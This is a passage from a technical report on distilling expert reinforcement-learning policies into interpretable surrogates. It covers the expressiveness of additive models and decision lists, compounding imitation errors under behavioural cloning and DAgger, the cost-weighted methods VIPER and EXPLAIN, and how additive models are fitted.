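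An additive model can represent the expert's policy with one pairwise term, which equals +1 where the features differ and −1 where they agree. The term can be shown as a heat map with four cells. A decision list can represent the policy with two-condition rules: if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, act; else if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, act; else wait. One-condition rules are not enough, because any single condition, such as x₁ = 1, covers one state in which the expert acts and another in which it waits.

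Pairwise terms also fail when three features interact. Suppose the expert acts only when an odd number of three binary features equal 1. To copy the expert, a model's scores on the four inputs with an odd number of 1s must add up to more than its scores on the other four. With only pairwise terms, the two sums are always equal, because each value of a pairwise function appears once in each sum (worked here).

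### Values can interact when choices do not

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) defines an interaction as the variation in an output that functions of single features cannot explain. By that definition even a plain "and" contains one. If all four corners are equally common, the function that equals 1 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise, is

¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

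The last term is an exclusive-or pattern, which adds a quarter where the features agree and subtracts a quarter where they differ. According to the paper, "and" and "or" are both exclusive-or with main effects added.

A policy that acts only when two binary features are both 1 needs no interaction term, because the score x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive in that case and negative in the other three. A policy only has to rank the actions correctly, so a GAM can copy an expert's choices exactly even when it could not reproduce the expert's value estimates. A GAM has difficulty when raising x₁ changes the preferred action from waiting to acting at one value of x₂ and from acting to waiting at another. Fern and colleagues worked from a related observation that in planning problems such as stacking blocks, compact descriptions of good policies are often much easier to find than compact descriptions of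 their values.

Pairwise terms also make a model harder to interpret, because part of a feature's own curve can move into a heat map without changing any output. *Purifying Interaction Effects* gives four models that compute the same function but seem to have contradictory interpretations. Moving everything that a single-feature curve can express out of the heat map solves this problem, since only the pure interaction remains. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) does this before drawing its plots. Without this step, a reader may mistake the effect of one feature for an interaction.

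### A pendulum that needs an interaction

Exclusive-or turns up in a classic control-laboratory experiment. Åström and Furuta (1996), in *Swinging Up a Pendulum by Energy Control*, consider a pendulum hanging from a pivot that a motor accelerates to the left or right. The state consists of the angle θ from the upright position and the angular velocity θ̇, both positive clockwise. The controller raises the pendulum's energy E to the level it would have at rest upright, rather than steering the angle directly, and a separate strategy catches the pendulum near the top. *A new swing up law for the Furuta pendulum* describes energy control as the usual approach to swing-up.

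If the pivot has acceleration u, the energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = −m u l θ̇ cos θ

where m is the mass and l is the distance from the pivot to the centre of mass. To add energy, u must have the opposite sign to θ̇ cos θ. Åström and Furuta's control law is

u = sat(k(E − E₀)) × sign(θ̇ cos θ)

E₀ is the target energy, k sets how strongly the controller reacts, and "sat" cuts the result off at the motor's maximum. While the energy is below target, E − E₀ is negative and the law accelerates the pivot in these directions:

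| | Turning clockwise | Turning anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Below the horizontal | right | left |
| Above the horizontal | left | right |

These are the same four corners as before, and all four occur during a swing-up. At 60° and 120° from upright, with the pendulum moving in either direction at half its natural frequency, the energy is below the target by 0.375 and 1.375 times mgl respectively (calculated for this report, with g for gravity). An additive policy over angle and velocity therefore cannot reproduce the law.

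Below the horizontal, though, velocity alone determines which way to accelerate, so a linear policy is enough. Åström and Furuta describe such a strategy, which accelerates at full power and reverses whenever the pendulum turns back. They note that it is optimal only while the pendulum stays below the horizontal. Within that range, each swing carries the pendulum further from its hanging position by 2 arctan n, where n is the motor's maximum acceleration as a multiple of gravity. This formula gives the number of swings the strategy needs to bring the pendulum up, which can be compared with Åström and Furuta's numbers for energy control.

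| Maximum acceleration (multiples of gravity) | Swings with energy control | Swings when velocity alone decides (worked here) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.333 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.577 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.241 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.128 | 10 | 13 |

The linear policy pushes in the wrong direction whenever the pendulum is above the horizontal. It still gets the pendulum to the top, but misspecification adds one to three swings. The comparison doesn't include catching the pendulum at the top, which may be harder because the velocity-only policy doesn't stop adding energy at the right level.

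A GA2M can represent the energy law because the pendulum's state has only two variables. A single pairwise term f(θ, θ̇) can therefore represent any policy. That term's heat map is a picture of the policy, and one could draw the same picture for a neural network. Good performance by a GA2M on the pendulum or Mountain Car is therefore not evidence in favour of additive structure. The restriction to pairwise terms begins to matter with more features. HalfCheetah has 17, which form 136 pairs, and each pairwise term depends on only two features.

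### Decision lists among the other classes

Rivest sorted his true-or-false decision lists by the number of conditions that one rule may join with "and", and wrote k-DL for the lists with at most k conditions per rule. Every decision tree of depth k fits inside k-DL, because each path from the root to a leaf becomes one rule with at most k conditions. The same conversion works for thresholds and for any number of actions. The reverse fails. The list

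if x₁, no; else if x₂, yes; else if x₃, yes; else no

has one condition per rule but depends on three features, and a tree of depth 1 tests only one.

Lists gain some of their power from the order of their rules. Rivest proved that k-DL contains every unordered description of the form "yes if any of these combinations holds" with at most k conditions per combination. He proved the same for descriptions that require all of several "or" clauses to hold, with at most k conditions per clause. His proof that k-DL contains more than these two forms together had an error, which *Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) corrected with a stronger theorem.

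One example is a function of five true-or-false features that returns x₁ unless the other four are all true, when it returns the opposite of x₁. A decision list with at most two conditions per rule can represent this function with nine rules and a default. For each of the other four features, two rules return x₁ if that feature is false. The ninth rule and the default return the opposite of x₁. An unordered description needs at least one combination of conditions that includes all five features.

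Any decision list can also be written as a sum. If rule i has weight 1/2ⁱ and each action's score is the total weight of the applicable rules that name it, the highest-scoring action is always the one the list assigns (derived here for any number of actions). For example, if rule 3 is the first that applies, rules 1 and 2 add nothing, and rule 3's action scores at least 1/8. All later rules together add at most 1/16 + 1/32 + …, which stays below 1/8 because the list is finite.

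If every rule compares one feature with one threshold, each condition contributes a step function of that feature, and the whole list is a GAM. If the features are true or false, the step functions become straight lines, because a line can pass through any two points. The list is then a linear policy. This is a known result for two outputs: Anthony (2004), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Threshold Decision Lists*, credits Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) with the proof that every one-condition list over true-or-false features is a linear threshold function. Rivest's three-rule list above, for instance, says yes exactly when

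−8x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₃ − 1 > 0

With continuous features the result no longer holds, as the two danger zones show. A linear policy may be unable to represent a list with three actions even when all the list's regions are convex (derived here). One example is "if x₁ < 0.5, A; else if x₂ < 0.5, B; else C" on a square with sides from 0 to 1. To match this list, a linear policy would have to score A and B equally along x₁ = 0.5, and A and C equally along the same line. Both score gaps would then be multiples of 0.5 − x₁, and so would the gap between B and C. That gap would not change sign at x₂ = 0.5, where the list switches between B and C.

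A rule such as "x₁ above 0.3 and x₂ below 0.6" is a function of two features, so a GA2M can represent a list of two-condition rules by the same weighting. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* uses a related idea to regroup the leaf rules of many trees into curves and heat maps. A rule with two conditions on the same feature, such as "x above −0.5 and below 0.5", needs only a curve.

A decision list is easier to read than its additive form because it shows the order in which the rules apply. In the additive form of a 20-rule list, the whole-number weights run from 524,288 down to 1. A reader would have to notice a step of 1 on one plot and work out that it decides the action only when the 19 larger steps are absent.

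Anthony studies a more powerful kind of list, in which each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Such a list can represent exclusive-or with two rules: if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, wait; else if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, act; else wait. The same method uses n rules to determine whether the number of true features among n true-or-false features is odd or even, while a plain "or" of such tests needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ tests, or 512 for ten features. Some functions still need very long lists. *Lower bounds for linear decision lists* (2019) reviews proofs of this for the function that determines whether two strings of bits share an odd number of ones. Anthony points out that these lists are equivalent to a type of two-layer neural network. A reader has to interpret a set of weights at every rule, so they lose much of what makes a decision list attractive.

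### How many examples a list needs

Rivest introduced decision lists because a computer can learn them efficiently. His procedure finds any rule that correctly classifies every remaining example it covers, adds it to the list, removes those examples and repeats. It never needs to undo a choice, because any list that fits all the examples also fits those that remain. It therefore finds a list that fits all the data whenever one exists.

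Such a list will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an error of at most ε on new examples if the number of training examples exceeds

(ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε

where N is the number of different lists in the class. If C conditions are available, N is at most 3ᶜ × C!, since each condition can be absent, lead to "yes" or lead to "no", and the rules can come in any order. Ten true-or-false features allow 21 conditions if rules use at most one feature, and 201 if they use at most two. For an error of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, this gives about 1,430 examples for one-condition lists and about 22,000 for two-condition lists (worked here).

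A neural expert can supply that many labels in moments. But the guarantee assumes that some list in the class matches the expert exactly and that new states come from the same distribution as the training states. The second assumption may fail once the surrogate chooses the actions. Finding the shortest list that fits the data is also NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, so a list from Rivest's procedure can be correct but longer than a reader would like.

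### Where the straight line wins

Let x₁ and x₂ be spread evenly over the unit square, and let the expert choose A when x₂ is greater than x₁ and B otherwise. A linear policy copies this exactly with the score x₂ − x₁. A list whose conditions each test one feature needs a staircase, as it did for the sloped boundary in Mountain Car. With m rules, rule i can be

if x₁ < i/m and x₂ > (i − ½)/m, choose A

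with B as the default. This divides the square into m vertical strips. In each one the list switches actions at a fixed height, while the true boundary climbs by 1/m. The errors form two triangles, each with two sides of length 1/(2m), so a strip contributes 1/(4m²) and all m strips together 1/(4m). An error of 1 per cent takes 25 rules and an error of 0.1 per cent takes 250 (worked here).

Choosing the rules better barely reduces the error. Steps of unequal width bring it down to 1/(4m + 2), the lowest error possible for a list of m two-condition rules (worked out here). Such a list contains at most 2m thresholds, and even the best arrangement of 2m horizontal and vertical cuts misclassifies that share of the square. With 24 rules the error is still 1.02 per cent. Single-condition rules can build the same staircase by cutting strips alternately from the left and bottom edges, but they need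 two rules for every step.

The linear Mountain Car policy that Kohler and colleagues printed has a gentler boundary between pushing left and pushing right. It rises by 0.08 in velocity across the valley, out of a full velocity range of 0.14. A staircase of m rules would disagree with the policy in about 14/m per cent of states, so reducing disagreement to 1 per cent still takes 15 rules in place of one linear boundary. This report's calculation ignores the small area where the car doesn't push.

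A GAM can represent the diagonal exactly, because its curves can be straight lines. An EBM can approximate it closely but not exactly, because its lookup tables hold one value for each bin of a feature. With 32 equal bins per feature, the setting in Nori and colleagues' 2021 experiments, half the area of the squares along the diagonal would be wrong, for a total error of 1/64, or 1.6 per cent. More bins reduce the error without adding curves to read.

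Rules compare worse with linear policies as the number of features grows. Suppose the expert acts when at least nine of 17 true-or-false features are true. A linear policy can count the true features and act if there are at least nine. In a decision list, even the first rule needs at least nine conditions to be correct, because with fewer, the remaining features could still swing the majority either way (derived for this report). Rules suit experts that react to a few features at a time, with exceptions, but a weighted sum is far more compact when many features each influence the decision a little.

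The table shows which policy classes can exactly represent which others. Unless otherwise noted in a row, features are continuous and decision lists are finite, with one threshold per condition.

| Classes | Relation | What separates them | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and GAM | GAM contains linear | Two danger zones | Nori and colleagues; example worked here |
| One-condition lists and GAM | GAM contains the lists | Diagonal boundary | Worked here |
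| One-condition lists and linear, true-or-false features | Linear contains the lists | Majority of three features | Anthony for two outputs; example worked here |
| One-condition lists and linear, continuous features | Neither contains the other | Two danger zones; diagonal boundary | Worked here |
| GAM and GA2M | GA2M contains GAM | Exclusive-or | Worked here |
| Two-condition lists and GA2M | GA2M contains the lists | Diagonal boundary | Worked here |
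| Two-condition lists and GAM | Neither contains the other | Exclusive-or; diagonal boundary | Worked here |
| Trees of depth k and lists with k conditions per rule | Lists contain the trees | Long chains of exceptions | Rivest |
| Linear and lists of weighted-sum tests, two actions | Lists contain linear | Exclusive-or | Worked here from Anthony's definition |
| GA2M and all policies, two state variables | Identical | Nothing | Worked here |

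## What does an imperfect copy cost over an episode, and how should it be fitted?

A misspecified surrogate has to disagree with its expert somewhere. When a policy makes a mistake, it changes the next state, unlike in one-shot prediction, where mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next one. The new state may be one the expert never visits, where the surrogate has no examples and is more likely to make another mistake.

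### How mistakes compound

The simplest way to fit a surrogate is behavioural cloning: run the expert, record its states and actions, and train the surrogate on them by ordinary supervised learning. Let ε be the share of the expert's states in which the surrogate picks a different action. Let the episode last T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper:

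cost of surrogate ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

For deterministic policies, the surrogate would make Tε mistakes on average along the expert's path, so the chance that it makes at least one is at most Tε. After the first mistake, it may incur the full cost at every remaining step, which adds at most T. The expected added cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

Suppose a car is driving on a narrow road with a drop on both sides. It receives no penalty on the road and a penalty of 1 for every step off it, and any mistake takes it off the road. The table shows the expected extra penalty, calculated for this report, if the surrogate makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of states.

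| Episode length | Car returns after 1 step | Car returns after 5 steps | Car never returns | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | about 1 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | about 2 | 70.5 | 160 |

Doubling the length of the episode nearly quadruples the number of steps the car spends off the road if it can't return, but only doubles that number if it can. When the copy makes mistakes in 1 per cent of states and the car can't return, the car spends an average of 114 of its 200 steps off the road, even though the copy's fidelity on the expert's states is 99 per cent.

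More data can't remove this performance loss if the surrogate is misspecified. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) divide the gap between an expert and its copy into three errors. Optimisation error comes from an imperfect search within the policy class, finite-sample error from too few demonstrations, and misspecification error from the limits of the class itself. A large network copying another network can push ε towards zero, but a linear surrogate's ε may have a minimum above zero, which the bound multiplies by T².

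### Training on the surrogate's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Refit the surrogate on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

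At the end, the designer keeps the surrogate that does best on validation.

After enough rounds, at least one surrogate in the sequence satisfies

cost of surrogate ≤ cost of expert + uTε′ + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The error ε′ is the lowest average error that any single policy in the class achieves over the states collected in all rounds. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake during the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

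DAgger does not remove misspecification, which is now part of ε′. It can even raise the error rate, because the surrogate has to match the expert in recovery states as well as on the usual path, and a linear policy that fits a narrow region well may fit a wider one badly. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which holds for linear regression with a penalty on large weights but not for decision trees.

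Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with linear policies. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller steered a kart using the colours of a 25 × 19 pixel image, on a track the kart could fall off. When trained by cloning, the controller kept falling off however many laps the human expert drove, because the laps were very similar and contained no examples of recovery. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Both methods trained the same class of policy, so the class did not limit the cloned controller. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

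Kohler and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale when they fitted about 40,000 linear, tree and small-network surrogates. Cloning trained them less efficiently than DAgger on both classic control tasks and the MuJoCo robots. These comparisons average over policy classes, so they don't show how much linear policies alone gained from DAgger.

### What a different loss changes

For years, researchers treated the T² as the price of cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it depends on the loss. They studied the log loss, which adds up log(1/p) over the recorded steps, where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and the policy class contains it, then with probability at least 1 − δ the surrogate's return falls short by at most

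8R × ln(2N/δ)/n

where R is the largest possible return, N is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of recorded episodes. Episode length enters only through R, provided that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T². Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can improve on this for every policy class, at least when the class contains the expert.

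Their proof counts episodes instead of steps. Until the first disagreement, the surrogate and the expert pass through the same states, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. An episode that contains a disagreement loses at most R. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) bases its measure of misspecification on the same quantity, the probability that a policy deviates from the expert at least once in an episode. This measure is strict, since a surrogate that makes independent mistakes in 1 per cent of states deviates in 87 per cent of 200-step episodes.

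If the policy class contains no exact copy, much of the improvement disappears. Foster and colleagues show that when the best available policy has a per-step error of ε, the guarantee for cloning that counts mistakes contains a term RTε. More data does not remove this term, and in general it can't be improved. When R equals T, the term is T²ε again.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that misspecification also makes errors grow with episode length under the log loss. Two invented surrogates illustrate the problem in episodes of 1,000 steps. Surrogate A copies the expert perfectly except in one episode in 1,000, which starts in an unusual state. Throughout that episode it gives the expert's actions a probability of only 1 per cent. Surrogate B gives the expert's action a probability of 99.6 per cent at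 every step. The average log loss per episode is

A: 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 100 = 4.6

B: 1,000 × ln(1/0.996) = 4.0

Cloning therefore selects B, even though A reproduces the expert's whole episode 99.9 per cent of the time and B only 1.8 per cent. If episodes lasted 100 steps, cloning would still select B, but B would then reproduce the whole episode 67 per cent of the time.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the distance between the surrogate's episodes and the expert's, then divide it by the smallest distance possible within the policy class. With the log loss, this ratio can grow in proportion to episode length, and in extreme cases it has no limit. For any method that sums a separate loss for each step, the ratio grows at least in proportion to episode length in the worst case. A more elaborate estimator that compares whole episodes keeps the ratio constant, but it requires an optimisation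 that is impractical for most policy classes.

That worst case uses separate parameters for every step and an extremely small misspecification, so the limit may not apply to a linear policy that uses the same weights at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues also studied softmax policies that are linear in a given list of features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the ratio constant for all of them. But those features may depend on the whole history, so this class is much richer than linear policies over the current state.

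Distillation has an advantage here because the designer can read the expert's action probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest mixing a little of the expert's probability into the surrogate's before taking the logarithm. This limits how much any one step can add to the loss, so a few states that the surrogate can't handle no longer dominate the fit. The error can still grow with episode length.

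### Weighting mistakes by what they cost

All the losses so far treat a disagreement in a harmless state like one in a critical state. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead weight each state by

w(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a)

where V and Q are the expert's values. If the three actions in a Mountain Car state have values of −80, −81 and −84, the weight is 4. If all three are worth −50, the weight is 0, and the surrogate may do as it likes there.

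The VIPER algorithm runs DAgger with one extra step. Before each refit, it samples a new training set from the collected states in proportion to their weights. A standard tree-learning program can then fit the surrogate without modification. If the expert supplies only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q-values.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a task with only two candidate policies, "always left" and "always right", in which counting disagreements with the expert selects always left and the weighted loss selects always right. The share of steps in which always left disagrees with the expert shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer, but the policy earns nothing. Always right disagrees in a substantial share of steps however long the episode, yet its return is less than 1 below the expert's. In a 300-step version, it could earn 299.5 when the expert earns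 300.

In experiments, VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. A tree with fewer than 1,000 nodes played Atari Pong perfectly, with the positions of the ball and paddles as input. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that they perform poorly whenever they approximate the expert poorly. Weighting the training states can shift a tree's mistakes to states where they do less harm, but it doesn't expand the set of policies the tree can represent.

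Kohler and colleagues' comparison gives some independent support. The weighted version of DAgger did best on Atari games, though even there the average surrogate fell well short of the expert. They couldn't use it on the MuJoCo robots, because the weights didn't work with the experts trained for those tasks.

VIPER's weight is also crude because it depends on the worst action, even if the surrogate would never take it. Suppose braking has a value of −10, coasting −10.1 and accelerating −100. The state gets a weight of 90, so the fit heavily penalizes confusing braking with coasting, even though their values differ by only 0.1.

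### EXPLAIN

Dispoto and colleagues assign each action its own penalty. Their method, EXPLAIN, learns from a fixed set of expert episodes, whereas DAgger and VIPER must keep querying the expert. Each recorded step contains the state, the expert's action and the expert's Q-value for every action.

The starting point is a known identity: the surrogate's return minus the expert's equals the total of the expert's advantages A(s, a) over the steps the surrogate takes. Bastani and colleagues use a version of it too. But the total runs over states that the surrogate visits, and a fixed data set contains only states that the expert visits. Dispoto and colleagues therefore adapt a bound from earlier work on safe policy improvement, which uses the expert's states and subtracts a penalty for the difference:

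J(surrogate) − J(expert) ≥ Ā − γ/(2(1 − γ)³) × D²

J is the expected discounted return and γ the discount factor. Ā is the expected advantage of the surrogate's actions in the states that the expert visits. It is zero or negative if the expert always takes the action it values most. D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. (The theorem from which they derive this prints the difference in return with the opposite sign, but the corollary and the algorithm have it the right way round.)

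The surrogate is a softmax regression, which is a linear policy that gives probabilities. To raise the right-hand side of the bound, EXPLAIN computes two gradients with respect to the weights:

advantage term = average of A(s, a) × ∇log π(a|s)

imitation term = average of (π(a|s) − π_E(a|s)) × ∇log π(a|s)

Here π is the surrogate and π_E the expert. Both averages run over the expert's recorded states, with actions weighted by the surrogate's own probabilities. The advantage term favours actions that the expert values highly. Subtracting the imitation term makes an action less likely if the surrogate takes it more often than the expert does. Each round updates the weights by

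weights ← weights + λ(advantage term − η × imitation term)

where λ is the step size and η sets the strength of imitation.

Consider a two-action example with invented numbers, in which the expert always pushes right, the surrogate pushes right with probability 0.6, and pushing left has an advantage of −4. The advantage term raises the score for "right" at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.96. The imitation term adds 0.192η, or about 0.002 at η = 0.01, the value Dispoto and colleagues used in their pendulum experiment. If both actions were equally good, only the imitation term would remain. At this η and reward scale, imitation does little except decide between actions that are about equally good. This weighting therefore suits a surrogate meant to replace the expert better than one meant to describe it.

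### How much the bound guarantees

At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant in front of D² is

0.99/(2 × 0.01³) = 495,000

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted return can't exceed 100. A deterministic surrogate that differs from a deterministic expert in even one state has a D of at least 1. The bound then guarantees only that the surrogate's return is no more than 495,000 below the expert's, although the gap can't exceed 100. To rule out a total loss, D would have to stay under √(100/495,000), or 0.014, so no action probability could differ by more than 1.4 percentage points in any state. A misspecified surrogate will rarely be that close to the expert. Even at a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is only 15 percentage points.

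The bound explains why the loss has two terms, but it guarantees almost nothing about the return in practice. The algorithm also departs from the bound, because Dispoto and colleagues replace D² with a sum of squared differences over all states, then estimate the gradient of that sum only from states the expert visited. EXPLAIN retains the main weakness of cloning because it ignores states outside the recorded episodes, although D covers them and the surrogate's mistakes may lead there.

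Foster and colleagues give a further reason not to expect a general guarantee. They constructed a family of two-step tasks in which a learner that interacts and sees the expert's values finds a policy as good as the expert's within a few episodes. A learner limited to recorded episodes may need vastly more, even if the recordings include the expert's values. They call a closely related construction somewhat contrived, so advantages may still help in ordinary tasks.

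The expert's values also hold only if the expert finishes the episode. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compare the problem to a learner that can't walk a tightrope as well as the expert. Suppose the expert crosses a gorge by rope in 10 steps, while a bridge takes 30. In the expert's values, the bridge has an advantage of −20. A surrogate that falls off the rope half the time should take the bridge, but training with VIPER's weights or EXPLAIN's advantages pushes it towards the rope. DAgger adds data on how the expert would balance, but this doesn't help if the surrogate's class can't express those movements. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend practising from states that good policies in the learner's own class can reach.

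### Three experiments with EXPLAIN

Dispoto and colleagues compared EXPLAIN with its imitation term alone, which amounts to cloning, on two control tasks with six random seeds each. The first task was to balance a pole on a cart. The expert, a deep Q-network, chose from 100 action values between 0 and 4π, and the chosen action applied a force of 3 × sin(action). The sine completes two cycles over that range, so most forces correspond to about four different actions.

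With 3, 5 or 10 recorded episodes, cloning came close to the expert's return. Adding the advantage term raised the average return and reduced variation between seeds. Dispoto and colleagues attribute this to the advantages showing that different actions can have the same expected return. Cloning requires the policy to reproduce the expert's choice among equivalent actions, which may follow no linear pattern, but the advantage term doesn't penalize a different choice among them.

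The design favours EXPLAIN, because the duplicate actions create the kind of harmless disagreement that advantages reveal. It is also a mild test of misspecification in the forces themselves, because near the upright position the force needed to balance the pole is roughly a weighted sum of the state features. A linear policy can select the available force nearest to any such sum z by scoring each force c as cz − c²/2 (worked here).

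In the second task, a version of Mountain Car with 50 levels of force, cloning was enough: the linear surrogate performed about as well as the expert after 5 or 10 recorded episodes. Dispoto and colleagues attribute this to the fact that individual errors do little harm in this task. They present the weights as clearly interpretable and read the large position weights of the first few actions as pushing left to build momentum. But the policy has 150 parameters, compared with nine in the three-action version, and reading the weights one action at a time ignores that the policy's choice depends only on differences between the actions' scores.

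The third experiment used data from a limit order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell a financial asset. At each step the agent bought one unit (long), sold one short, or did nothing (flat). Its reward was the position times the next price change, so a short position earned 1 if the price fell from 101 to 100. The expert estimated the value of each action with XGBoost, a large ensemble of decision trees, from features that included the time, prices and volumes. XGBoost's importance scores were high for most features and gave no sign of a simple strategy.

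The linear surrogate earned a profit that Dispoto and colleagues call satisfactory next to the expert's. Its weights revealed a simple rule based on the volumes at the best prices:

if the volume on offer to buy exceeds the volume on offer to sell, go long; if it is smaller, go short; otherwise stay flat.

The weights on the two volumes were about equal in size and opposite in sign, so the choice between long and short depended mainly on the difference between the volumes. For example, if buyers want 500 units and sellers offer 300, the agent buys. This makes sense to a trader, because strong demand tends to push the price up.

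It is the best example of a distilled linear policy from which a reader can learn something about the expert, but it provides little evidence about sequential decisions. The experiment had no transaction costs, and the expert needed only the first round of value estimation, which considers just the immediate reward. A wrong trade lost money once and did not lead to worse states. The profit comparison also used the full linear policy, so it doesn't show what the two-volume rule would earn by itself. With transaction costs, frequent switching between long and short could make the rule unprofitable.

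### High fidelity and poor performance

If a surrogate agrees closely with its expert, it is tempting to assume that it has captured what makes the expert good. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested that assumption for networks that predict a number. He defined the linearity score of a network f as

λ(f) = 1 − (mean squared difference between f and its best linear copy)/(variance of f)

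A score of 1 means the linear copy reproduces the network exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

On a data set of medical insurance costs, the network scored 0.92, so its linear copy matched it closely. The table shows each model's R², the share of the variation in actual costs that it explained.

| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
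| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear model fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The faithful copy did worse than a simple linear model, losing all of the network's advantage. This is unsurprising, because on the same data no linear copy can beat the linear model that best fits the costs. The gap is oddly large, though. If all three figures came from exact fits on one data set, a linear correction could remove 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained (this report's calculation), and a well-trained network should already have found that correction. Imperfect training or a small test sample may have exaggerated the gap.

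Eshbaugh's experiment on California house prices bears more directly on policies, because the data change after training. He trained a network on data from the middle 80 per cent of incomes, then tested it on that range and on the richest and poorest tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle range and among the richest, even though the copy was less accurate than the network in the middle range (its typical error was 0.2 larger) and more accurate among the richest (0.09 smaller).

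A surrogate policy causes this kind of shift through its own actions. Its fidelity is measured on the expert's states, so the score stays the same when the surrogate moves into states where it was never tested. One error then leads to the next, a form of feedback that regression does not have.

Scores like λ need even more care when the surrogate copies Q-values, because a policy depends only on how the actions rank within each state. Suppose values range evenly from −200 to 0 across states, and the better of two actions always has a value only 1 higher than the other. A surrogate that swaps the two values in every state has an R² of 0.9997 but always chooses the wrong action (calculated for this report). Fitting advantages instead avoids part of this problem, because subtracting V(s) removes the variation between states that hides the differences between actions.

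## How are additive policies built, and what have they achieved?

A linear policy needs only one weight per feature, but an additive policy needs a whole curve for each. A program must learn these curves together, because the best shape for each one depends on the others. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed three main ways to do this. Researchers have since used additive policies to control a wind farm, a walking robot, a supply chain and a computer network, all in simulation.

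### Backfitting

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced the weighted sum in standard regression models with a sum of smooth functions. They estimated each function with a scatterplot smoother, which fits a smooth curve to data points. Early models mostly used smoothing splines, flexible curves with a penalty on bending.

Backfitting fits the curves one at a time. As SAS's *Backfitting and Local Scoring Algorithms* explains, it subtracts what all the other curves currently explain from the output and fits one feature's curve to the remainder, called the partial residual. It then does the same for the next feature and keeps cycling until the curves stop changing.

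Suppose a heating controller is the expert (the numbers are invented). It adds 2 kW when it is cold outside and 4 kW when the room is below its target. The two conditions usually go together. In six recorded states, both hold twice, neither holds twice, and each holds once without the other. The average power is 3 kW. For a yes-or-no feature, smoothing just means averaging, so the program starts by comparing the average power in cold weather, 4.67 kW, with the average in mild weather, 1.33 kW. It credits the weather with 3.33 kW, which is too much, because cold weather has taken some of the credit for cold rooms. The next passes correct this:

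| Pass | Effect of cold weather | Effect of a cold room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 kW | 3.56 kW |
| 2 | 2.15 kW | 3.95 kW |
| 3 | 2.02 kW | 3.99 kW |

Hastie and Tibshirani's local scoring algorithm extends additive models to outputs such as probabilities, so it can fit a policy that chooses between two actions.

### Boosting in small steps

An EBM also visits the features in turn, but it never fits a whole curve at once. Nori and colleagues set out the procedure in their 2021 paper:

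1. Sort the values of each feature into bins that hold about the same number of examples.
2. Grow a shallow decision tree that predicts the output from the first feature alone.
3. Multiply the tree's predictions by a small learning rate and add them to that feature's lookup table.
4. Work out what remains unexplained, and do the same with the next feature.
5. After the last feature, return to the first, and repeat for hundreds of rounds.

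Each tree uses only one feature, so the model can't learn interactions at this stage. In their experiments, Nori and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, 300 rounds and trees with at most three leaves. With these settings, the first tree in the heating example would attribute only 0.03 kW to cold weather before the program moved on to the room, so the order in which the program visits the features hardly matters.

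The EBM adds pairwise terms after the curves are finished. For each pair of features, a method called FAST fits very simple tree-like models to the remaining errors, then ranks the pairs by how much error these models remove. The EBM then learns heat maps for the best pairs in the same small steps it used for the curves. This avoids fitting a full heat map for every pair.

### One small network per feature

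Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each feature its own small neural network, added up the outputs, and trained all the networks together by gradient descent. On ordinary prediction tasks, these models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow trees, and about as accurate as the best existing generalized additive models.

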